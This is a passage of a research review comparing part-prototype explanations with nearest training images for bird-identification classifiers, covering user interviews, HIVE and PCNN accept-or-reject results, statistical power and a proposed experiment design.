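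In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They chose the users to cover a wide range of knowledge of both birds and AI, and interviewed each for about an hour. Three of the five researchers had also worked on HIVE.

Each participant saw three real Merlin results: a correct one, a mistake that experienced birders also make (a marsh wren identified as a house wren), and a mistake that no person would make. The interviewers then introduced four kinds of explanation for these results, in random order. One was a heatmap, and another showed similar training photos of the predicted species. A third listed concepts (named features such as "long beak") with a score for each. The fourth boxed regions of the user's photo and showed matching parts of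 training photos, as ProtoPNet does.

The team had no access to Merlin's model, so it designed all four explanations itself and told participants that it had. Participants were therefore judging the idea of a part-prototype explanation, presumably with sensible matches. But in the study by Davoodi and colleagues, lay people rejected most of the matches made by a real ProtoPNet.

Fourteen of the 20 participants named part-prototypes as a favourite. They said birders identify birds by their parts and teach each other the same way. They also liked seeing the relevant parts in their own photo without needing to know the words for them. Most complaints were minor. Five people found the display cluttered, three found some prototypes ambiguous, and three found some uninteresting, such as those showing feet, which distinguish very few species.

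Everyone found the training photos easy to understand, but eight people called them uninformative. Merlin already shows photos of each species it suggests, and four participants thought photos chosen for their similarity added little. Five complained that whole photos give a general impression without showing which features the AI used. One participant, who knew AI well, said examples would feel like "cheating interpretability" unless the model worked by grouping similar photos. Another expected examples to mislead beginners when species differ only subtly, as happened to lay people with dog breeds.

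Kim and colleagues propose that Merlin draw boxes on the user's photo that open to show the matching prototype and a short description. Experts and users would help select the prototypes, and dull ones, such as feet, would be removed. This would reduce clutter, but if the software only hid those prototypes while the model still used them, the explanation would omit part of the reason for the label.

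### What users wanted explanations for

Before they saw any mock-ups, eight participants asked to see how confident the app was. Confidence is much easier to show than an explanation, and it was enough for the most accurate teams in the 2022 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

After seeing the mock-ups, 14 people said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves. Seven wanted to know when to trust the app, and four wanted to learn how to take photos or recordings that the app could identify more easily. Three people, all with a strong AI background, wanted to help the developers, for example by tapping a boxed piece of tree to report that it was not part of the bird.

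HIVE and the accept-or-reject experiments did not test learning, the most popular use of explanations. Their participants could have judged the model's labels poorly and still learned more about birds. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which explanations helped students learn to tell two bird species apart. But one Merlin user pointed out that a convincing explanation for a wrong label would teach a learner the wrong bird. Learners therefore also need to spot the app's mistakes.

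Knowledge of birds made little difference to the popularity of part-prototypes. Going by the participant numbers in the paper, four of the seven beginners, five of the six intermediate birders and five of the seven experts named them as a favourite. Knowledge of AI seems to have made more difference to people's opinions of examples. Only one of the seven people who knew little about AI called them uninformative, compared with seven of the other 13. These counts come from interview comments, so someone who did not make a complaint may still have agreed with it.

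People with little AI background tended to find the concept scores overwhelming, while some AI experts wanted more numbers. Most participants were curious about how the app worked but would not have gone to much trouble to find out. The exceptions were mainly AI developers and people with an unusually strong interest in birds.

All 20 participants used the Merlin app, and all but two had at least started watching birds, so even the beginners were not typical lay people. Ford and Keane argue that methods such as ProtoPNet often rely on a familiarity with the subject that non-experts lack. Someone who knows that wrens differ in their eyebrow stripes can use a box drawn around a bird's eyebrow, so the crowdworkers in HIVE may not share the enthusiasm of Merlin's users.

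### The popularity of nearest images

Whole training images did much better in a survey reported in *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020). Mechanical Turk workers saw a picture, the model's label and two explanations, and chose the better explanation. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten easy categories such as ships and aeroplanes. One of the six kinds of explanation showed the nearest training images, and the other five marked or masked parts of the picture.

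People chose the nearest images in 89.6% of the comparisons that included them. GradCAM++, a refinement of GradCAM, came second with 50.8%, and the other four methods scored between 33.7% and 47.7%. The survey did not include part-prototypes, so its results don't contradict the Merlin interviews. Both results are compatible with people liking parts best, whole images next and heatmaps least, although no study has confirmed that order on a single set of pictures.

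In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (NeurIPS 2020), Jeyakumar and colleagues caution that their results show which methods appeal to non-experts, not which are superior. In the published reviews, one reviewer asked whether the survey had defined "better". Another wanted participants to guess whether the model was right, with a control group that saw no explanation, to show whether the explanations helped.

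The same reviewer pointed out that people can prefer nearest training images because these hide a flaw in the model. Suppose a model recognises aeroplanes by the sky around them. A heatmap would expose this by marking the sky, but workers may reject it because marking the sky looks wrong to most people. They may prefer the nearest training images because these show aeroplanes, even if the network picked them for their sky.

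The survey's results for heartbeats also suggest that people can prefer an explanation without being able to use it. Workers chose nearest examples 84.8% of the time for electrocardiogram traces, almost as often as for pictures. Yet Jeyakumar and colleagues did not expect the average worker to understand these traces, and gave workers the true answer in the attention-check questions. The workers probably liked seeing that two traces had a similar shape, which doesn't require knowing whether either heartbeat is normal.

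Lay people in the 2021 experiment might well have liked the nearest images of dog breeds, even though the images made their judgements worse. Popularity also doesn't reflect risks that users don't see, such as the private information that training images can expose. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn developers to check for this. Part-prototypes carry a similar risk if the display includes their source photographs.

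No preference study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown the same people both whole training images and part-prototypes. Borycki and colleagues asked participants in *ProDG* which method they preferred, but did not include whole training images among the choices. Pardyl and colleagues asked each participant to rate the consistency of 21 learned parts, also without whole images for comparison. The Merlin interviews, which had 20 participants and used invented explanations, are therefore still the best evidence on whether people prefer whole training images or part-prototypes.

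### Feeling of understanding

In HIVE, Kim and colleagues asked participants three times to rate how well they understood the model's reasoning, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average across all studies was 3.7 after the introduction, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after participants learned their scores. Participants thus felt they understood the method before using it, and doing the task barely changed their ratings. Learning their scores lowered the ratings more, and several participants said they had expected to do better.

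The supplementary material for *HIVE* gives the ratings for each study, so they can be compared with performance. The table covers the four-option task on CUB, where chance accuracy is 25%. The last column includes only pictures the model labelled correctly.

| Explanation | Understanding after introduction | After task | After seeing score | Right species chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 71.2% |
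| BagNet | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 33.8% |

GradCAM's users chose the right species most often but, after the task, rated their understanding lowest. BagNet's users rated their understanding highest, though they chose the right species much less often than GradCAM's users. These two ratings differ by about two and a half standard errors. Ratings and scores agree better for the prototype models, since ProtoPNet's users had higher ratings and scores than ProtoTree's. However, ProtoTree's users still rated their understanding above "fair" when they scored barely better than chance.

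Participants may have been right that they understood the method. In the accept-or-reject task with ProtoPNet, they rated the similarity of the matched regions at 2.9 out of 4 on average when they accepted the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it, so they relied on similarity, as the model does. One Merlin user similarly said that poor matches would make them doubt the app. But HIVE's participants still accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, and understanding the method doesn't help much when the matches for a wrong species also look good.

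At the end of each study, participants stated how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead of the one with explanations. On average they wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 for automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for self-driving cars. HIVE's ProtoPNet was 79.9% accurate on birds, so by the low-risk average a model without explanations would need about 86.1%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored slightly below that in the work of Nguyen and colleagues, so the typical participant would have kept ProtoPNet.

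People demanded this extra accuracy just after learning how little the explanations had helped them. They may have valued explanations for other reasons, and some wrote that they wanted to be able to question or check a model. Others would have given up explanations for one more point of accuracy. The question probably also raised the figures, because asking people what it would take to switch suggests that the other model should be better.

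The increase with risk is even harder to interpret. One participant wrote that the higher the risk, the more accurate the model had to be for them to feel confident using it, which is a sensible standard with or without explanations. The 10.9 points for self-driving cars may therefore partly measure how much accuracy people want from a car rather than how much they would give up for an explanation.

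### How much a display can hold

Merlin's users complained of clutter even with only a few boxes on the screen. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of lengthening explanations that use named concepts instead of image parts. In the study, 125 people recruited through Mechanical Turk each saw ten pictures of scenes, such as bedrooms, and guessed which of four labels a model had given each one.

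Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. As they marked which concepts, such as a bed or a lamp, were in the picture, the software updated the score of each label. For each label, a fourth group saw ten example images that the model had given that label. Unlike nearest neighbours, these images were not chosen for their similarity to the picture.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Median time per picture | Model's label predicted |
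|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images per label | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People took more time with longer lists and missed more of the concepts in the picture. They also spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. But their predictions of the model's label were about equally accurate with all three lists.

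People with example images did almost as well in less time. Their accuracy was 4.8 points lower than that of the group with 8 concepts, but this difference is smaller than its standard error, which is around 7 points if the groups were of similar size. The concept groups also had an advantage, because software used their answers to score the labels and the highest-scoring label counted as their choice. People with example images had to make the comparison themselves. Whole images may therefore be an efficient way to convey what a model means by a label, at least for scenes that everyone recognises.

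Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit on how many concepts people recognised and on their stated preferences, since people's predictions did not get worse with more concepts. When participants chose among explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Many preferred 16 to 8 although the longer list had not led to better predictions. They had a reason to prefer longer explanations, because they were told how often each explanation agreed with the model, and longer ones agreed more often. This advantage could not affect the prediction results, because the task used only pictures for which the explanation and the model agreed.

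A limit of 32, as for named concepts, would probably be too high for part-prototypes. Checking an image for a named concept such as a lamp takes a second or two, whereas HIVE's participants spent up to five seconds on each pair of image regions. At five seconds each, going through all 2,000 prototypes of a full ProtoPNet for CUB would take almost three hours.

Designers can also let users decide how much to see. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people mock-up heatmaps, concepts and part-prototypes for bird pictures, in one static and three interactive versions. One interactive version had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation, and half the participants said this made explanations less overwhelming. Another showed the name of the bird part when users pointed at a prototype, which would help with the ambiguous prototypes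 that Merlin's users complained about.

The last version let users edit the bird, for example by changing the colour of its wing, and see how the explanation and the label changed. Half the participants found this overwhelming. With six parts to edit there were 64 possible birds, and in 61 of 72 trials people changed one part at a time and then changed it back. Some still used the edits to work out what a confusing explanation meant. Participants liked the version with part names significantly better than the static one, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions.

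## How far the studies can be compared

A direct comparison of whole training images and part-prototypes would randomly assign people to one or the other and give everyone the same task. None of the three studies that produced most of the accept-or-reject results on birds did this. HIVE had no group that saw only whole training images, and neither the 2022 study nor *PCNN* had a group that saw ProtoPNet or ProtoTree explanations. *PCNN* does compare its classifier with part-prototype models, but only on how often the models label pictures correctly. The two kinds of explanation therefore have to be compared across separate studies, whose results are only partly comparable.

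### Seven results on one scale

All three studies used roughly equal numbers of right and wrong predictions on CUB and published how often people accepted each kind, so readers can calculate Youden's index for every group.

| Study | Display | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 study | CHM-Corr with boxes | 85.99% | 46.55% | 39.4 |
| 2022 study | No explanation | 89.87% | 58.78% | 31.1 |
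| 2022 study | Nearest images, predicted species | 96.3% | 66.78% | 29.5 |
| PCNN | Nearest images, five species | 79.78% | 50.69% | 29.1 |
| HIVE | ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| PCNN | Nearest images, predicted species | 90.99% | 77.72% | 13.3 |
| HIVE | ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Ranking the results across studies would put the condition with no explanation second, ahead of both prototype models and all three displays of nearest images. This is probably because the studies gave people very different amounts of help besides the explanation.

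| | HIVE | 2022 study | PCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mechanical Turk workers | Prolific users | Volunteers at the researchers' institution |
| Entry test on the task | None | Five questions, all to be answered correctly | None |
| Predictions judged per person | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Species name | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
| Images shown before each question | None | Six of the predicted species | None reported |
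| Model's confidence | Hidden | Shown | Apparently shown |
| Classifier's accuracy on CUB | 79.9% (ProtoPNet) | 83.3–85.8% | 88.6% |

The six images matter most for the "no explanation" row, because they gave people in that group something like a field guide. HIVE's participants, by contrast, saw nothing of "Species 90" except what the explanation contained.

The confidence score is even more useful. Nguyen and colleagues report ResNet-50's accuracy above various confidence levels. Based on those figures, a rule that accepts every label with at least 90% confidence would accept about 81% of the right labels and 18% of the wrong ones. Its index would be 62, far above any human group in the table. The people without an explanation could see this score and reached only 31, so they made poor use of it, but it still gave them an advantage over people who never saw one.

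The classifiers also make different mistakes. *PCNN*'s classifier had already corrected some of ResNet-50's errors by comparing pictures, and its remaining errors probably involve the birds that look most alike.

The two groups that saw nearest images of the predicted species show the combined effect of such differences. Their displays were almost the same, yet their indices differ by 16 points, about four times the standard error. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree also differ by 16 points, within a single study. ProtoPNet's 19.6 lies between the two results for nearest images, so whether it looks better or worse than whole images depends on which of those results it is compared with.

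The entry test may explain less of the 16-point gap than it seems to. Such a test can raise a group's average only if people differ in ability, and the volunteers in *PCNN* probably differed little. The scores of those who saw one species had a standard deviation of 9.5 points. Random variation alone would produce a standard deviation of 9.1 if everyone had the same 55% chance of judging each of the 30 predictions correctly. An online sample, however, may include more careless people for a test to remove.

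The closest thing to a shared control for comparing ProtoPNet with nearest images is a GradCAM heatmap with three example images. HIVE tested this control on CUB, where ProtoPNet's index was 0.4 points lower. In the 2021 experiment, where everyone saw three random images before each question, nearest images scored 4.7 points below GradCAM on dogs and 4.1 above it on ImageNet. The dog result would put ProtoPNet about 4 points ahead of nearest images, and the ImageNet result would put it about 4 points behind. Both differences are small compared with the sampling error, and neither nearest-image result comes from a bird dataset.

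### Errors at their ordinary rate

Even within one study, the better display depends on how often the model is wrong. The pool in *PCNN* was half wrong, while the classifier is right on 88.59% of CUB test pictures. If q is the share of predictions that are right, then

accuracy = q × (share of right predictions accepted) + (1 − q) × (share of wrong predictions rejected)

Weighted by the classifier's accuracy of 88.59%, the score for people who saw only the predicted species is 0.8859 × 90.99 + 0.1141 × 22.28, or 83.2%. For people who saw five species, it is 76.3%. The five-species display scored ten points higher in the experiment but would score seven points lower in ordinary use. Someone who accepted every prediction would score 88.6%, higher than either group.

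Images from five species give the best result when the model is right less than 70.7% of the time. Above that accuracy, images of the predicted species alone do better than images from five species, but above 71.2%, accepting every prediction does better than either display.

The same reasoning gives a break-even accuracy for every display in the first table. Rejecting labels pays off as long as people catch more errors than they throw away right answers, which is true when q is below

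(share of wrong rejected) / (share of wrong rejected + share of right rejected)

| Display | Break-even accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest images, predicted species (2022) | 90% | 85.5% |
| No explanation (2022) | 80% | 85.8% |
| CHM-Corr with boxes (2022) | 79% | 83.3% |
| Nearest images, predicted species (PCNN) | 71% | 88.6% |
| Nearest images, five species (PCNN) | 71% | 88.6% |
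| ProtoPNet (HIVE) | 63% | 79.9% |
| ProtoTree (HIVE) | 52% | about 82% |

Only the 2022 group shown nearest images would improve on its classifier in ordinary use. This advantage is fragile because it depends on people having rejected fewer than 4% of correct labels. If they had rejected 8%, the break-even point would fall to about 81%, below the classifier's accuracy.

All these figures assume that people would behave the same way whatever the error rate, but they would probably accept more labels from a model that is usually right. Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much that could help. In *PCNN*, the group with five species told right labels from wrong ones with a separation of 0.82 standard deviations. Suppose lay people with that ability checked every label from a classifier that is right 88.59% of the time, using the best possible threshold for accepting labels. They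 would reject only the most obvious mismatches, about 2% of the wrong labels and 0.2% of the right ones. Overall accuracy would be just 0.05 percentage points higher than if they accepted every label, a gain of about three of the 5,794 test pictures.

Overall accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. Out of 1,000 ordinary predictions by *PCNN*'s classifier, 886 are right and 114 are wrong. At the rates in the experiment, people who see one species would reject 80 right labels and accept 89 wrong ones, while people who see five species would reject 179 right labels and accept 58 wrong ones. The five-species display therefore helps people catch 31 more errors but leads them to reject 99 more right labels, so it is better if accepting a wrong label is more than about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

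In a survey of a protected bird, accepting a wrong label may well be worse than rejecting a correct one. A false record may stay in the database for years, whereas rejecting a correct label may only lead an expert to take a second look. For a casual user of a bird app, the two mistakes probably matter about equally.

A pool of pictures in which half the labels are wrong can also resemble real use. By my arithmetic from the tables of Nguyen and colleagues, ResNet-50's confidence is below 75% for about 17% of CUB test pictures, and it mislabels almost exactly half of these. An experiment with many errors could therefore represent the doubtful labels that software would pass on to a person. The existing experiments don't quite do this, because their correct predictions came from all levels of confidence and included many easy ones.

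### How large a difference the studies could detect

A study can miss a real difference because it has too few participants. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of finding a difference of the size they care about. With the usual 5% significance level and two groups of n people, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly

2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of individual scores.

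| Study and measure | Standard deviation | People per group | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE, four-option task, ProtoPNet | 30.3 points | 50 | 17.0 points |
| HIVE, accept-or-reject accuracy, ProtoTree | 15.2 points | 50 | 8.5 points |
| PCNN, accept-or-reject accuracy | about 9 points | 27 and 33 | 6.4 points |
| 2022 study, accept-or-reject accuracy on CUB | about 8 points | about 59 | 4.1 points |

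The last column assumes that both groups in a comparison have the same standard deviation, except for *PCNN*, where both standard deviations are known. The accept-or-reject rows show differences in accuracy. When half the predictions are right, the same difference is twice as large in Youden's index, so HIVE could reliably detect only differences of about 17 index points or more.

HIVE's scores vary more mainly because Kim and colleagues asked each person fewer questions. In ProtoPNet's four-option task, each person saw four pictures, so one answer moves a person's score by 25 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 25 points. ProtoTree's users each saw ten predictions, five right and five wrong. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 15.1 points, and the actual figure was 15.2. There is no sign here that prototypes affect people more unevenly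 than whole images do.

People differ a good deal in how readily they accept predictions, even if they differ little in how well they judge them. ProtoTree's users accepted 66.0% of right predictions on average, with a standard deviation of 33.8 points, whereas chance alone would give about 21 points on five questions. A study of overreliance therefore needs more participants than a study of accuracy.

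In the 2022 study, marking the matching patches raised accuracy by 3.5 to 4 points. The difference between whole images and part-prototypes may well be no larger, so a study comparing them should be able to detect a difference that small. If the standard deviation is 8 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 40 people per group, 4 points takes 63, and 3 points takes 112. HIVE had groups of 50 but asked each person only ten questions, so it would usually have missed differences of any of these sizes.

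Asking each person more questions also reduces the number of people needed. If skill varies by about 3 points between people, as the figures from *PCNN* suggest, going from 30 questions to 60 would cut that number by almost half. Fatigue limits how many questions each person can answer, especially with ProtoPNet's long explanations.

### Multimodal models as participants

Large samples are slow to recruit, so some researchers ask whether an AI model could take the participants' place. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave adapted versions of five published user studies to 14 multimodal models, which accept both text and images. They compared how the models and the original participants ranked the explanations. The average rank correlation was 0.65 out of 1. The best model, GPT-5 mini, averaged 0.88, and the worst, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 0.31.

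The average correlation is encouraging but less precise than it looks, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, so without ties the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A model that ranked them at random would get a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time. The 14 models were also trained on much of the same text, so their agreement can't be counted as 14 independent results.

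None of the five studies involved classifying photographs or used part-prototypes. The closest was about relying on an AI's advice. Models had to decide from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, either alone, with an AI's prediction and a list of important features, or with a prediction and the two nearest training cases. In the original study, people did best with the nearest cases, and all 14 models ranked the conditions in an order that correlated positively with people's. But the nearest cases were rows of data, and the group without an explanation also had no prediction, so comparing the two groups can't separate the benefit of the examples from that of the prediction.

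Kenny and colleagues explain when a model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Suppose people score 60% with one display and 65% with another, while the model scores 80% and 83%. The model is 20 points too high on the first display and 18 on the second. It still ranks the displays correctly because its errors differ by only 2 points, less than the human difference of 5. The order would flip if the model's error on the first display were more than 5 points higher than its error on the second.

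Across 26 pairs of conditions, the models reproduced the human order more often when the human difference was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54). This suggests that models are most dependable for large differences, which a small human study can find anyway. The difference between whole images and part-prototypes is probably small, so a model's errors could easily outweigh it.

Birds raise a further problem, because a multimodal model standing in for a lay participant should have trouble telling two terns apart. The model may recognise the species at once, or may have seen CUB's photographs and labels in its training data, and hiding the name wouldn't prevent this. Kenny and colleagues had a similar problem with a task on short biographies, where the models were so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers. They left that task out of their main results.

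Even a correct ranking would not show whether a display helps in ordinary use. That depends on the shares of right and wrong labels that people accept, which the method is not claimed to reproduce. Repeated answers from one model also cannot replace the differences between people that determine how large a study must be.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using the method to complement user testing, for instance by choosing which explanations to pilot with people. Researchers could also use a model to check a planned task for shortcuts. If the model can answer from the class numbers and percentages after the pictures are removed, participants can too.

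### A head-to-head experiment

A fair comparison needs the same predictions in every group. The better way to get them is to train a nearest-neighbour classifier and a part-prototype model on the same network, and to use only pictures to which both give the same label, right or wrong. Each explanation then shows what its own model used, but mistakes shared by two models may be harder to spot than ordinary ones. Retrieving nearest images afterwards for a single classifier would also keep the predictions the same, but those images would play no part in its decision.

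ProtoPNet should be one of the models because most of the evidence concerns it, but it would be unfair to judge all part-prototypes by it. Nguyen and colleagues list 86.5% accuracy for TesNet on CUB, about five points higher than for ProtoPNet with the same kind of ResNet-50. TesNet also produced the matches people liked best in the study by Davoodi and colleagues. Repeating the experiment with TesNet would show whether a poor result is specific to ProtoPNet or applies to part-prototypes in general.

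Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, recommend comparing different formats of explanation with the same content. Whole images and parts can't have exactly the same content, but extra groups can isolate what differs. Six groups would be enough:

| Group | Shown beside the picture and its label |
|---|---|
| Random images | Five random training images of the predicted species |
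| Nearest images | The five nearest training images of that species |
| Part-prototypes | Its five strongest prototypes, outlined in their source photographs, with the matching regions and scores |
| Source photographs | The same source photographs without outlines or scores |
| Nearest images with rivals | The nearest image from each of the five most probable species |
| Part-prototypes with rivals | The best-matching prototype from each of the same five species |

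The main comparison is between nearest images and part-prototypes. If the group with plain source photographs does as well as the group with outlines, the matching adds nothing and prototypes work only as another set of example images. The random images stand in for a field guide, which any user could have. The last two groups test whether showing rival species helps as much with parts as it seems to with whole images, and whether it mainly makes people more suspicious.

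Participants should see numbers instead of species names, and no extra images before a question. The outlines should come from a method that traces the score back to the pixels, since the standard rectangles often mark the wrong place. The software should assign participants to groups at random and exclude careless ones with simple attention checks, not with a test of the task itself. ProtoTree would need a separate experiment, because a path of present and absent prototypes can't be cut to five pictures without changing the explanation.

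The study needs two parts with different error rates. In the first, participants would judge labels in which the classifiers have little confidence, about half of them wrong, and should not see the confidence scores. In the second, different participants would judge an ordinary stream of predictions, roughly 15% of them wrong. They would all know this error rate in advance and see the confidence scores. The results of the second part should be compared with those of a simple rule that accepts labels above a fixed confidence score.

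Detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy takes about 112 people per group, or 672 for the first part, if each person judges 30 predictions and scores vary as much as they did in 2022. The second part needs at least as many people, because if 15% of the labels are wrong, each person sees only four or five wrong ones in 30. Kim and colleagues name the time and expertise needed to design the study and its screens, rather than cost, as the main difficulty. They paid $70 for a heatmap study with 50 people, at $12 an hour. At that wage, 672 people working for half an hour would cost about $4,000 before fees.

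The researchers should report the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels separately, along with Youden's index, the time per prediction and the accuracy of the final decisions. Their analysis should allow for differences between pictures as well as between people. Participants who reject a label should then choose the species from several candidates or say they don't know. No experiment on CUB has yet measured this choice with either kind of explanation.
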